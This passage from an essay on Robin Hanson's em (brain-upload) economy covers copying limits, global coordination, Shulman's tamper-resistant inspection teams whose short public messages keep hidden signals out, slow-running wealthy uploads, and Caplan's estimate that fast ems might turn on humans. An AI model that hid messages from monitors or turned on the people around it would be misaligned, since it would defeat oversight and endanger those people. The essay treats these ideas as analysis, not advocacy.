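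He also proposes a free public library of all known states, so that nobody could gain power by hoarding discoveries. But uploads could copy a discovery from the library at almost no cost, so an explorer would have to earn her living from each new state before it became public. A few explorers might be enough to supply everyone, and an employer could have short-lived copies do this work without caring whether they enjoyed it.

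### What would change the outcome

Anders Sandberg notes on his blog that economists have no good tools for analysing a world like this. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he suggests looking for the smallest changes to Hanson's assumptions that would radically alter the result, for example by making lives precious or change slow.

A limit on copying may be the most direct way to stop uploads who accept the edit from becoming more common. If each upload and its copies could use only that upload's original share of hardware, and one upload in 1,000 accepted the edit, the proportion would still be one in 1,000 after any number of rounds. The edited upload could earn more than her neighbours, but she couldn't use the extra income to support a larger population of copies. A tax that took all the extra income from the edit could have much the same effect. Bostrom suggested something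 similar in 2004, when he argued that people might need a worldwide policy to change which traits help a mind multiply.

The law would have to cover nearly all of the hardware. If a thousandth of it were outside the law's reach, and lines there grew 10% faster than elsewhere, those lines would be the majority after the same 73 rounds. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could stop the rush to low wages, but says it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. Countries would also be tempted to cheat. If one country's economy doubled every four weeks, while that of a neighbour that didn't cheat doubled every eight, the first economy would be about 90 times larger after a year than if it had grown at the neighbour's pace.

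Shulman thinks superorganisms could make such a treaty enforceable. Each side would contribute copies of its trusted members to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, and each inspector could raise the alarm alone. Their messages would be short and public so nobody could hide secrets in them, and regular resets to a saved state would stop inspectors from carrying home what they had learned. A country could then admit foreign inspectors without revealing its defences.

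Shulman says that the same machinery could enforce a tyranny just as well. Superorganisms make it easier to escape ruinous competition, but also easier for one group with bad values to rule for ever. He advises people to choose, test and educate the earliest uploads with great care, because their characters might determine which outcome occurs. Coordination could also narrow the range of minds, since inspectors who can prevent a line from multiplying can also prevent anyone from becoming, or making, a kind of mind that the authorities dislike.

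Wealth would protect some minds without any agreement. In Hanson's scenario, ordinary humans live comfortably at the edges of the em economy on what they own. Uploads could do the same, and would need less money if they ran more slowly. Alexander gives the example of an upload who costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved only $10. At a thousandth of that speed she costs 10 cents a year, which her savings earn at 1% interest. She can continue indefinitely, though each week of her life takes about twenty years. Alexander imagines whole communities living like this, surrounded by an inhuman economy.

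They would depend on the ems in that economy to respect their property. Caplan thinks human-like ems would be dangerous neighbours for rich humans who no longer contribute anything. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives through 25 years in about nine days, so a human generation contains a thousand em generations. If each em generation had a 0.1% chance of turning on the humans, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. By Caplan's reasoning, more robot-like ems would be safer neighbours, so the selection that makes the working population less human might also help the wealthy survive.

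If owners do keep their property, they don't have to be productive, and their own choices matter again. A rich Ruth could keep her grief, lose her afternoons and refuse every edit for a thousand years. She could also pay to run minds that she would never become and that no employer would hire. The mind at 4 has her values, though she can't reach it by small steps, and running it would cost her no more than running a copy of herself.
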